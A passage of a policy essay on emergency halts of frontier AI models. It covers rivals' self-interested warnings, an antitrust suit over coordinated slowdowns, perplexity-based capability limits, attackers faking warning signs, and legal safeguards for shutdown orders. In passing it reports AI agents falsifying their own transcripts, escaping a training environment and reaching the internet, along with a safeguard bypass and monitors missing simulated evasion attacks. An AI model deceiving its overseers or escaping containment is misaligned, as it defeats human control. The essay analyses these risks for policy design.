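The same year, Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed the legal shops. A halt to open-weight releases could likewise win support from both biologists who fear misuse and companies that sell access to closed models.

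Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages convey less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge. A chief executive's post in favour of slowing AI down is cheap talk if it commits the company to nothing.

Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a costly signal is more convincing only if it costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one. Withholding a finished model can be such a signal, because the delay is a bigger sacrifice for a lab that privately thinks the model is safe to sell.

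### How far a warning should move a listener

The more likely a speaker is to warn about a safe model, the weaker their warning is as evidence of danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is dangerous, and every speaker in the table would certainly warn of a real danger. The speakers differ in how often they would warn about a safe model. The neutral source would do so only by mistake, 5 percent of the time.

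| Speaker | Chance of a warning without danger | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral source | 0.05 | 20 | 1.96% |
| Mildly interested rival | 0.1 | 10 | 0.99% |
| Strongly interested rival | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20% |
| Rival who almost always warns | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11% |

In the earlier invented example, an operator who could not check an alarm should halt if the probability that it is real is above 0.83 percent. By that threshold, the first two warnings would justify a halt and the last two would not, even if all four speakers used the same words.

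Even a little suspicion that a speaker is a rival greatly weakens a warning. If the official sees a one in five chance that an apparently neutral speaker is a rival who almost always warns, the warning's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 4.5. The chance of danger is then 0.45 percent, too low for a halt.

A warning against the speaker's own interest can be stronger evidence than a neutral party's warning. Suppose a company would admit a danger in its best-selling model only half the time when the danger was real, and would report one by mistake 1 percent of the time when there was none. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 50, enough to raise the chance of danger from 0.1 percent to 4.8 percent. The same company's reassurance would be weak evidence of safety, because it would fail to admit a real danger half the time.

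Several warnings are weaker evidence than they seem if their sources share an interest or copy one another, as with repeated alerts from one faulty sensor. A second company that only endorses the first company's statement may add almost no new evidence.

### The pause letter and the charge of regulatory capture

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics suspected that some of the signatories wanted time to catch up. Elon Musk, who signed, had incorporated a new AI company that month. The terms suited a company that was behind, because it could have kept training until it matched GPT-4. But the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and neither ran a competitor to OpenAI. No leading lab paused, so nobody found out whether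 Musk's company would have complied. It released its first model that November.

Anthropic faces the opposite suspicion, that a company near the front wants rules to hold others back. This would be regulatory capture, in which a company or industry bends regulation to its own benefit. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, Dario Amodei replied that the company had backed a California law whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that harming startups would harm Anthropic's own customers. This is a good answer about startups, but it doesn't address the effect on large rivals.

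Amodei (2026) revived the dispute in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf's argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, since even a company with genuine concerns might be the wrong one to decide how fast everyone goes.

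Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips AI developers use, urged them to "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

### The antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior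 staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone and asked the US government to support a global effort.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals agree on restraint among themselves. Earlier cases support this distinction. In 1961 the Supreme Court protected railroads that had lobbied for laws against their competitors in trucking, whatever their motives. But in 1978 it refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids endangered the public. AI companies that privately agreed to slow down might therefore be unable to defend the agreement by citing safety.

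The companies' better defence is that they made no agreement. The posts publicly supporting an essay are some evidence of a shared view, but they set no date, limit or penalty. The four companies also compete with each other, so a slowdown could not give each of them an advantage over the rest. It could still protect all four from newcomers or, as the plaintiffs allege, benefit them at their customers' expense.

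Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for one. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Trump had rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight less than two weeks after the suit.

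The suit puts a sincere company in a difficult position. If it stops alone, less careful rivals may overtake it. If it offers to stop when they do, it shows that it would accept the halt it recommends, but the plaintiffs could cite the offer as evidence of collusion.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

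They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and normally measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it further by rewarding good results.

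Who benefits would depend on where the labs set the limit. If they set it at the score of OpenAI's newest model, OpenAI could keep that model and nobody could overtake it on this measure. If they set it at the score of an older model, OpenAI would have to hold back while others caught up. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whom the proposal favours.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss misses much of a model's capability, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates the first point with two OpenAI models that had about the same loss. On a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149.

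Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its objections might be strategic, but people outside both companies had already made similar ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a simple limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow progress. They think labs could game it, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

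In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If that holds for the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because labs facing a limit would put more effort into other methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure, so the objection is sound whatever Anthropic's motives were.

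### When the rival is another country

American and Chinese officials each have reason to think that restraint would help the other side. If only American labs halted, Chinese labs could catch up. If both countries halted, the United States would keep its lead, so Beijing could see a joint halt as a way to hold China back. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes obstructing other countries' AI development. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which makes slowing down look like giving up that role.

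These suspicions now also affect domestic arguments. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" for opponents of a slowdown. Tech industry allies criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI's dangers on a panel with two Chinese scholars. Capelouto also cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

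There is evidence of covert Chinese activity. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that users in China had used its models to write comments and images claiming that data centres raise Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI believed a contractor for Chinese provincial governments was responsible, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, reports that House Republicans have begun investigating possible foreign sources of opposition to data centres.

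This evidence doesn't show that China created the opposition, or even that the posts changed many minds. AEI's *How China is meddling in America's AI debate* quotes OpenAI calling the American argument "a legitimate debate". The Bitcoin Policy Institute makes a weaker argument by pointing out that Chinese state media criticise American data centres while Beijing pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. That shows which outcome Beijing would prefer, but a resident of Oklahoma may object to a data centre for unrelated reasons.

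In 1982 President Reagan made a similar accusation, suggesting that foreign agents had helped instigate the American campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The FBI later concluded that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. Claims that data centres raise electricity prices should likewise be checked against utility bills and power-market records, regardless of who paid for the posts.

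### Four tests of sincerity

Officials can test whether a caller means what it says, but each test can give the wrong answer.

| Test | How an insincere caller could pass | Why a sincere caller might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept the same halt? | It has just released a model and has nothing else ready | Its own systems don't have the fault |
| Does it disclose the evidence? | It selects the worst results from many tests | Publication would help attackers |
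| Does it bear a cost? | It expects to gain more than it loses | Less careful rivals would overtake it |
| Does it allow verification? | It controls what inspectors see | Inspectors could leak valuable secrets |

A halt with the same terms for everyone can affect rivals very differently. If one company released a model last week and its rival planned to release a better one next month, a three-month halt on new releases would mostly hurt the rival. The order of steps matters too. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and each side could present its plan as fair.

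OpenAI passes the disclosure test fairly well. Pachocki published its perplexity record and proposed common limits in the same post, while acknowledging that the disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that OpenAI gave up something of real value by disclosing it. Anthropic published its own curve within two weeks.

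The evidence on cost is less clear. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure. An agent had just escaped from its training environment, so engineers had repairs to make whether or not the company believed in slowing down.

A company's lobbying is useful evidence of whether it means what it publishes. When OpenAI released a set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin praised some of them but pointed to its executives' support for Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly rules. Brockman was the committee's biggest donor, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). By September the company's position had changed. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules and endorsed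 four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. That is plausible, but donations and votes on bills will be better evidence of OpenAI's position than the announcement.

Anthropic has gone furthest on verification. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment. Such secrecy protects legitimate business interests, but it would also help an insincere company hide false claims.

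### Judging the evidence apart from the speaker

A rival's motive affects how much officials should trust its claims, but not the result of a test that someone else repeats. Suppose a rival gives officials a prompt that makes a competitor's model write working attack code. Officials can run the prompt themselves, on that model and on others. If it works only on the accused model, the finding is valid even if the rival benefits from it. If it works equally well on the rival's own model, there is no case for halting only one of them.

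A rival's motive can still affect which evidence it sends. If a model produces something alarming in 1 percent of attempts, a rival that makes 1,000 attempts will have about ten alarming examples to send. Officials should ask how many attempts the rival made and for the results of all of them, or have a neutral laboratory run a new set.

Who gives a warning often matters less when officials can check it. After any of the four warnings in the first table, the chance of danger is between 0.056 and 3.1 percent, the range in which the operator in the invented example should check first, whoever gave the warning. The speaker's motives become decisive when the evidence is secret or the danger is too fast to check, because officials then have little evidence except the speaker's word.

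## Faked warning signs and shutdowns provoked by an attacker

An attacker can invent a danger instead of exaggerating a real one, as a rival might. If a certain sign leads officials or operators to halt an AI system, anyone who can produce that sign can cause the halt without controlling the system.

An attacker could fake a warning sign, for example by forging a log or a message that seems to come from an escaped agent. They could also stage an incident by setting up a real model to misbehave. If they seized the shutdown channel, perhaps by stealing the password of somebody who can order a halt, they would not need a warning sign.

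An operator can expose faked evidence by showing that the event never happened. If an attacker provoked a real incident, the records will confirm it, so the operator has to find out whether the model would have behaved the same way without the attacker. Stopping the model may still be right if it is doing real damage, but one person's scheme probably doesn't justify cutting off every user.

### Shutdowns that hackers have caused

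In 2021 criminals caused the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, apparently without reaching the computers that control it. Blount (2021), chief executive of Colonial Pipeline, described the events to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office system. Nobody knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread, so a supervisor ordered a halt to keep the attack from reaching the control network. Staff then took about fifteen minutes to shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline.

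The pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the shutdown led to panic buying and shortages. Full service began to return about five and a half days later, so restarting took roughly 500 times as long as stopping. Tucker and Fox (2021) report in *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* that the company paid a $4.4 million ransom and the Justice Department recovered most of it.

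The attack was real, and Blount defended the shutdown as the right decision. The hackers wanted money and may not have expected the pipeline to stop. But an attacker who wanted to stop it would only have needed to make Colonial's staff unsure how far the intrusion had gone. Colonial also let any employee stop work on safety grounds, which is sensible when a halt does little harm but riskier for a pipeline that supplies 50 million people.

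Hackers also caused two shutdowns in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia, with malware called Triton. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US Department of Justice alleges that a Russian government researcher and others designed it to disable the plant's safety system while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault that made the safety system stop part of the plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) traces the shutdown to a failed check of the safety system's code.

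E&E News reports that the August shutdown lasted more than a week and that the hackers apparently hadn't meant to cause it, since it exposed them. The shutdown was fortunate, because the plant's safety system was no longer reliable. But an attacker who wanted to stop the plant could have exploited the same weakness without deceiving anyone, because the safety devices act without human approval when enough of them agree.

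The earlier shutdown, in June, had looked like an equipment fault. The manufacturer's specialists tested the controller, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted with the hackers still in its systems. Investigators of an unexplained AI halt should consider whether somebody caused the apparent fault.

### Forged traces and a false news report

Hackers attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware called Olympic Destroyer. They compromised hundreds of computers, took down internet access and disrupted broadcasts, as The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics* reports. They also planted evidence pointing to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

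Analysts at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery, according to its research site, Securelist. A hidden part of the program listed the software tools used to build it, and the list exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. But the rest of the file contained code that only much newer tools could have produced, so somebody must have copied the list. The analysts had noticed the match within days of the attack but didn't blame Lazarus then because the match seemed "too good to be true".

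Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence with at least 95 percent confidence, more than two and a half years after it happened. Russia denied involvement. Kaspersky showed within weeks that the evidence was forged, but even that would be too slow for someone who had to decide within an hour whether to halt an AI model.

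A false report can do damage within minutes. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers falsely reported on the Associated Press's Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell, briefly cutting the value of the S&P 500 companies by an estimated $136.5 billion, according to KQED. Prices were back near their earlier levels by about 1:13 p.m., The Washington Times (2013) reported. Most shareholders therefore lost nothing, although anyone who sold at the bottom lost money.

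Newsday reported that some traders blamed automated trading for the size of the swing. The hoax tweet never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so traders could have checked there before selling. An automated system could halt an AI just as hastily, and the halt might take much longer to reverse than a fall in share prices.

### No known case involving AI

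No attacker is publicly known to have provoked an AI halt. The main halts of 2026 followed real events, including the break-in at Hugging Face and a working bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, whatever its importance. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful fake might look like an honest false alarm, especially if the evidence stayed secret, and because attackers had few halting powers to exploit until recently.

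False signs of AI misbehaviour are already easy to produce. Anyone could write posts like those on the abandoned German website that claimed to come from OpenAI's agents. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify their own transcripts, so a company's internal records can also mislead.

An attacker who can bypass a model's safeguards can stage an incident more easily. British testers built a bypass for Fable 5 within hours of its release. If officials halt a model whenever somebody shows that it can produce attack code, anyone with a working bypass can trigger a halt. The demonstration may be real, but it isn't evidence that the model is acting on its own or has become more dangerous.

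The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act counts the pursuit of any unintended goal as loss of control. An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards and gives it a harmful goal might therefore create legal grounds for an order without forging anything. The concealment trigger doesn't require harm either, so it could be easy to stage. The bill's proportionality requirement helps only if officials recognise that a staged episode is minor.

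### The attacker's calculation

An attacker gains on average from provoking a halt if

q × G > K

where q is the chance that the sign brings about a halt, G is what the halt is worth to the attacker, and K is the cost of producing the sign, including the risk of punishment. G can be very different from the damage. An extortionist cares about the ransom and an investor about the fall in a share price. A hostile state may want the damage itself, or may want to take an AI system away from network defenders just before another attack.

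In an invented example, a convincing fake warning sign costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of causing a halt that does $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, or $200 for every dollar the attacker spends. An attacking state that valued each dollar of damage at only one cent would gain more than it spent. If the operator required a second source of evidence, faking both might cost $500,000 and succeed 1 percent of the time. The expected damage would then fall to $2 per dollar spent, and the same state would have no reason to try.

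Requiring more evidence also means missing more real problems. In the earlier detector example, halting at every alarm gave a net gain of 4.8 units a year, and each needless halt lost 10 units. One successful fake about every two years would wipe out that gain. If the operator responded by ignoring the alarm, the attacker would still benefit, because the operator would also ignore real alarms.

Checking each alarm before acting on it makes the system much harder to exploit. Even if half of the fakes passed the check, an attacker would need nearly six fakes a year to cancel the net gain of 29.1 units. However, checking also slows the operator's response and causes it to miss some more real emergencies.

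AI monitors already miss many attacks, so there is reason to be cautious about making them less sensitive. Axios cites an Anthropic test with 40 simulated attacks designed to evade its monitoring. The monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. It may be better to keep the monitor sensitive and require more evidence before an alert leads to a broad halt.

### Defences and the time they take

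The table compares five defences. The delays are rough guesses and assume that the operator has prepared in advance.

| Defence | What it makes harder | How an attacker might still succeed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources of evidence | Causing a halt with one forged report | Control both sources | Minutes to hours |
| Authenticated logs | Changing records after an event | Stage a real event, or control the machine that writes the log | Seconds to minutes |
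| A second channel | Using a hijacked account to order a halt | Take over the second channel too | Minutes |
| Limited scope | Stopping many users with one fake | Produce the same sign in many accounts | None for the first pause, but possibly hours before a wider halt |
| Fast restoration | Causing a long outage | Repeat the attack | None before the halt, but time for safety checks before the restart |

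Two sources are useful only if one break-in can't corrupt both. If two detectors each give a false alarm on 1 percent of days, independently, both will give one on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But an attacker who controls a server that feeds both detectors can set them off together. At Petro Rabigh, the malware had infected at least six safety controllers, so agreement among them was weaker evidence than it seemed. For an AI incident, the provider's account records and network traffic recorded by another company would be a better pair.

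Authenticated logs use digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each entry can also include a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. These checks can show that nobody has edited a record since the system signed it, but not that the record was accurate in the first place or that nobody staged the event.

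A second channel can be as simple as phoning an official back on a number agreed beforehand. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to work out who controls each shutdown mechanism and how to contact them. A list of this kind would also help companies recognise a forged order, but it has to be kept where intruders can't reach it. When Petro Rabigh's security staff added login codes sent by text message, the hackers changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes.

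If the harm a halt could avert halved every ten minutes, delaying the halt for a ten-minute phone call to authenticate the evidence would lose half the benefit. The operator can avoid much of this loss by pausing the suspicious account or agent immediately, then authenticating the evidence before any wider halt.

Limiting the scope of the first pause reduces both the harm of a false alarm and the attacker's reward. But if similar behaviour in many unrelated accounts justifies a wider halt, an attacker who knows this might open many accounts and produce that pattern. The operator should check whether the accounts are unrelated, for example by looking at when they were created and who pays for them.

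Restoring service quickly also leaves an attacker with less to gain from a shutdown. The draft AI Kill Switch Act suggests moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This would help most if customers had practised the switch, and less if the earlier version shared the suspected fault. Restarting too soon can be dangerous, as OpenAI found in July when its agents reached the internet a day after hacking tests resumed.

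### Whether a shutdown switch creates a new danger

Opponents of mandatory shutdown mechanisms argue that a switch meant to stop dangerous AI would also give attackers a way to stop useful AI. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls such a mechanism a backdoor and warns that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power and water systems. An attacker who controlled the switch could disrupt many of these services at once.

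The article's comparison with the Clipper Chip is less convincing. It says a flaw that researchers found in 1994 let unauthorised parties exploit the government's backdoor. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published that year, let users keep the chip's encryption while escaping government access. A closer parallel would be an AI shutdown switch that silently fails when somebody needs it. Triton's designers apparently wanted the refinery's safety system to fail this way, so engineers have to protect a shutdown mechanism against being disabled as well as being set off.

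Supporters can reply that the ability to stop a model already exists wherever a company controls the servers. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes a local cut-off as technically trivial, since somebody can unplug a cable. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out any order, so the government would not get its own remote switch. Refineries also keep safety systems that hackers can attack, because operating without them would be more dangerous.

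This is a good reply for shutdown mechanisms that each company controls separately, but it doesn't remove the risk. A fast, well-tested switch is more useful to an intruder than an improvised shutdown that needs ten engineers. The draft bill requires companies to maintain the switch and requires the Secretary to verify that companies have obeyed an order, but it doesn't require companies to protect the switch from hackers or authenticate orders. The Secretary could cover both in the shutdown standards the bill requires, but those standards would be voluntary.

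The objection is stronger against a switch shared by many companies. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. An AI that cut its connection to the authorities would then shut itself down. But an attacker could also stop the chips by blocking the message, without forging anything, and an ordinary network fault could do the same. Letting the chips run for a day without the message would protect against short interruptions, but would also let a dangerous system run for another day.

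## Rules that limit false alarms and abuse without slowing a real halt

Police in England and Wales can normally hold a suspect without charge for 24 hours. For a serious offence, a senior officer can extend this to 36 hours, and only a court can extend it further, up to 96 hours. Convicting the suspect requires much stronger evidence than the arrest did. A law on AI halts could similarly let an official stop a model within minutes on reasonable suspicion, but require better evidence to keep it offline for a month.

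### Why the required proof should rise

The threshold formula doesn't imply this by itself. The cost of a halt's first week can't be recovered, so an official deciding whether to extend the halt for a second week should compare only the second week's cost and benefit. If these are the same as in the first week, the threshold stays the same.

The benefit of a halt usually changes because narrower remedies become available. Suppose each week of the halt in the invented example costs 10 units and the halt averts 60 percent of a 2,000-unit loss, so the threshold is 0.83 percent. A week later, engineers finish a filter that costs almost nothing and averts 50 percent of the loss by itself. The full halt now averts only another 200 units, so the threshold rises to 5 percent.

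The evidence also improves with time. If investigators have had the logs for a month and found nothing, the danger is probably less likely than it first seemed. And a longer halt is more useful to a rival or a censor, so there is more reason to guard against abuse.

### An illustrative schedule

The table applies this idea to a government order that halts one company's public model. The deadlines are judgement calls, although the first has a precedent. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the US Supreme Court generally allowed 48 hours between a warrantless arrest and a judge's decision on whether there were grounds for it.

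| Stage | Evidence | Who bears the burden of proof | What ends the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | Specific facts from two independent sources, or from one if the harm could be done before anybody finds a second | The company, which must show that the warning is false | It lapses after 48 hours unless the government gives a court its evidence |
| Day 3 to day 7 | A test that reproduces the danger, or records of harmful conduct | The government | It lapses on day 7 unless a judge extends it |
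| Day 8 to day 30 | Proof that the risk more likely than not exceeds a level stated in the law, and that no narrower measure would be enough | The government | It lapses on day 30, or once the company meets published conditions for a restart |
| Beyond day 30 | Clear and convincing evidence of the same, which independent testers have checked | The government | It lapses every 30 days unless a court renews it |

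The later stages require strong proof of a risk, not proof that a disaster is coming, so the risk itself may be small.

The breadth of a halt matters as well as its length. One unexplained alert should be enough to pause a single account or experiment. Halting every company's models would cost far more, but a danger that broad might leave no time to gather proof. Cutting the first stage of such a halt to 24 hours would be safer than demanding more evidence at the start.

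Companies and officials could both exploit the deadlines. A company might withhold its logs until the order lapsed, so time spent withholding them should not count toward the deadline. An official might let an order lapse and issue a new one, so a second order based on the same facts should begin at the stage the first had reached.

The schedule would let some dangerous models return to service. A model that hides its behaviour well might return after a week because nobody could reproduce what it had done. The government could still require closer monitoring under ordinary regulation, but that would protect people less than a halt.

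### Published triggers and reasons

Publishing triggers in advance guards against both shutdowns ordered on a pretext and missed emergencies. Chatham House recommends AI crisis powers that start automatically under pre-defined conditions and remain subject to courts and transparency rules. The Cato Institute suggests replacing vague phrases such as "national security" with concrete triggers. However, attackers can learn from published triggers which signs to fake and which to avoid. A law could limit this risk by making public the kinds of danger and evidence that justify a halt while keeping the settings of particular monitors secret.

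Canada's experience shows that judges can enforce a precise trigger. In February 2022 the government declared a public order emergency over the "Freedom Convoy" protests. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld an earlier ruling that the declaration was unlawful, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The law required reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence, and the judges refused to extend this to economic damage from blockades.

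The government lost partly because of the reasons it published. Canada's *Emergencies Act* requires ministers to explain a declaration to Parliament within seven sitting days. The judges found that the explanation contained a good deal of speculation and little hard evidence of violence, except at one border crossing. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author had assisted one of the challengers' lawyers, adds that the security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade was not a threat to national security. The court faulted the cabinet for not obtaining another assessment. An official who halts an AI model without running an available test should likewise lose the benefit of the doubt.

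Publishing the reasons for a shutdown can expose an attack method, so some delay is sensible. A court could see everything immediately, and the public could receive the reasons within two weeks, without the technical details of any flaw that can still be exploited. But secrecy also damages trust in honest decisions. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the World Health Organization withheld the names of most of its emergency advisers until the emergency ended, which made accusations of industry influence harder to answer.

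An emergency AI halt should lapse automatically if officials give their reasons late, because a duty to give reasons is weak if nothing happens when officials ignore it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but they must immediately tell other states, through the United Nations, which rights they have suspended and why. In April 2020 the committee that monitors the covenant complained that several states had taken emergency measures against COVID-19 without notifying other states, but it had no power to cancel the measures.

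### Equal treatment of comparable models

A requirement to treat comparable models alike helps expose pretexts, even when the evidence is secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain suspended its obligations under the covenant and the European human rights convention so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 its highest court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions, partly because British suspects who posed the same threat remained free. The judges didn't have to decide how dangerous any detainee was.

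Inconsistent actions can also cast doubt on an official's stated aim. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, points out that President Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy production while his administration obstructed wind power. Trump may have had other reasons to oppose wind farms, but a court could reasonably ask what they were.

An equal-treatment rule should require the government to test comparable models and explain any difference in treatment. These steps should come after the first 48 hours so that they don't delay an urgent halt. If the rule required identical orders instead, one false alarm could take five companies' models offline.

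### Sunset clauses and automatic court review

A sunset clause ends a shutdown order on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This limits the damage from false alarms and from orders issued on a pretext, but a real danger may last past that date, and an attacker could wait for the order to expire.

The US National Emergencies Act shows how a sunset clause can fail. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress ended them in 1976 and made future emergencies expire after a year unless the president renewed them. It also gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's consent and required itself to consider doing so every six months.

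Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security* judges that all these safeguards proved ineffective. Presidents renew emergencies with a signature, and for more than forty years Congress ignored the votes due every six months. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overrule the executive by a resolution that isn't sent to the president. Congress in practice now needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency, as Deeks and Eichensehr explain in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*. A president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can therefore keep an emergency going.

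Repairing the law has been difficult even with support from both parties. The ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A coalition letter published by the Niskanen Center reports that a House committee passed the bill by unanimous voice vote in 2024 and that a Senate committee passed matching provisions 13–1, but neither bill became law. The Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) announced another attempt in August, with a complaint that an emergency from Jimmy Carter's presidency was still in effect. An AI shutdown law should therefore require, from the start, someone other than the issuing official to renew an order.

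Automatic court review limits false alarms and abuse without slowing a real halt, and it spares the company from having to sue. The drawback is that judges must decide technical questions quickly, with help from neutral experts. Without a deadline, review can come far too late, as it did over Kashmir. Canada's emergency lasted nine days, but the appeals court ruled nearly four years later.

### Compensation and penalties

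Compensation for mistaken halts shifts some of their cost to the government and helps people who did nothing wrong. Canada's Emergencies Act provides for compensation and lets claimants appeal to an independent assessor.

Compensation can also discourage a regulator from ordering a justified halt. Until 1988, US pesticide law made the Environmental Protection Agency pay owners for stocks of products it had suspended and then banned. Critics argued that the potential bills discouraged the agency from acting, and Congress sharply limited the payments. Full compensation for taking a large AI provider offline could be expensive enough to have the same effect. A separate fund could cover customers' direct losses up to a limit, without reducing the regulator's budget.

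A court deciding on compensation could ask whether the shutdown order met the standard of proof, given the evidence officials had or could easily have obtained. Compensation should not depend on proving that the danger was never real, because investigators may be unable to tell. If the order met the standard but was an honest mistake, a smaller fixed payment would be fair.

Personal penalties are aimed at officials who invent a pretext for a shutdown, but an official who fears prison may hesitate in a real emergency. These penalties should apply only to officials who knowingly deceive, for example by fabricating a test result. For cases that are harder to prove, *Manufactured Emergencies* recommends that courts stop deferring to officials when there is reason to believe they have lied about an emergency or grossly exaggerated it. This milder sanction would deter abuse without threatening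 officials who were merely wrong.

### Reviewing halts and decisions not to halt

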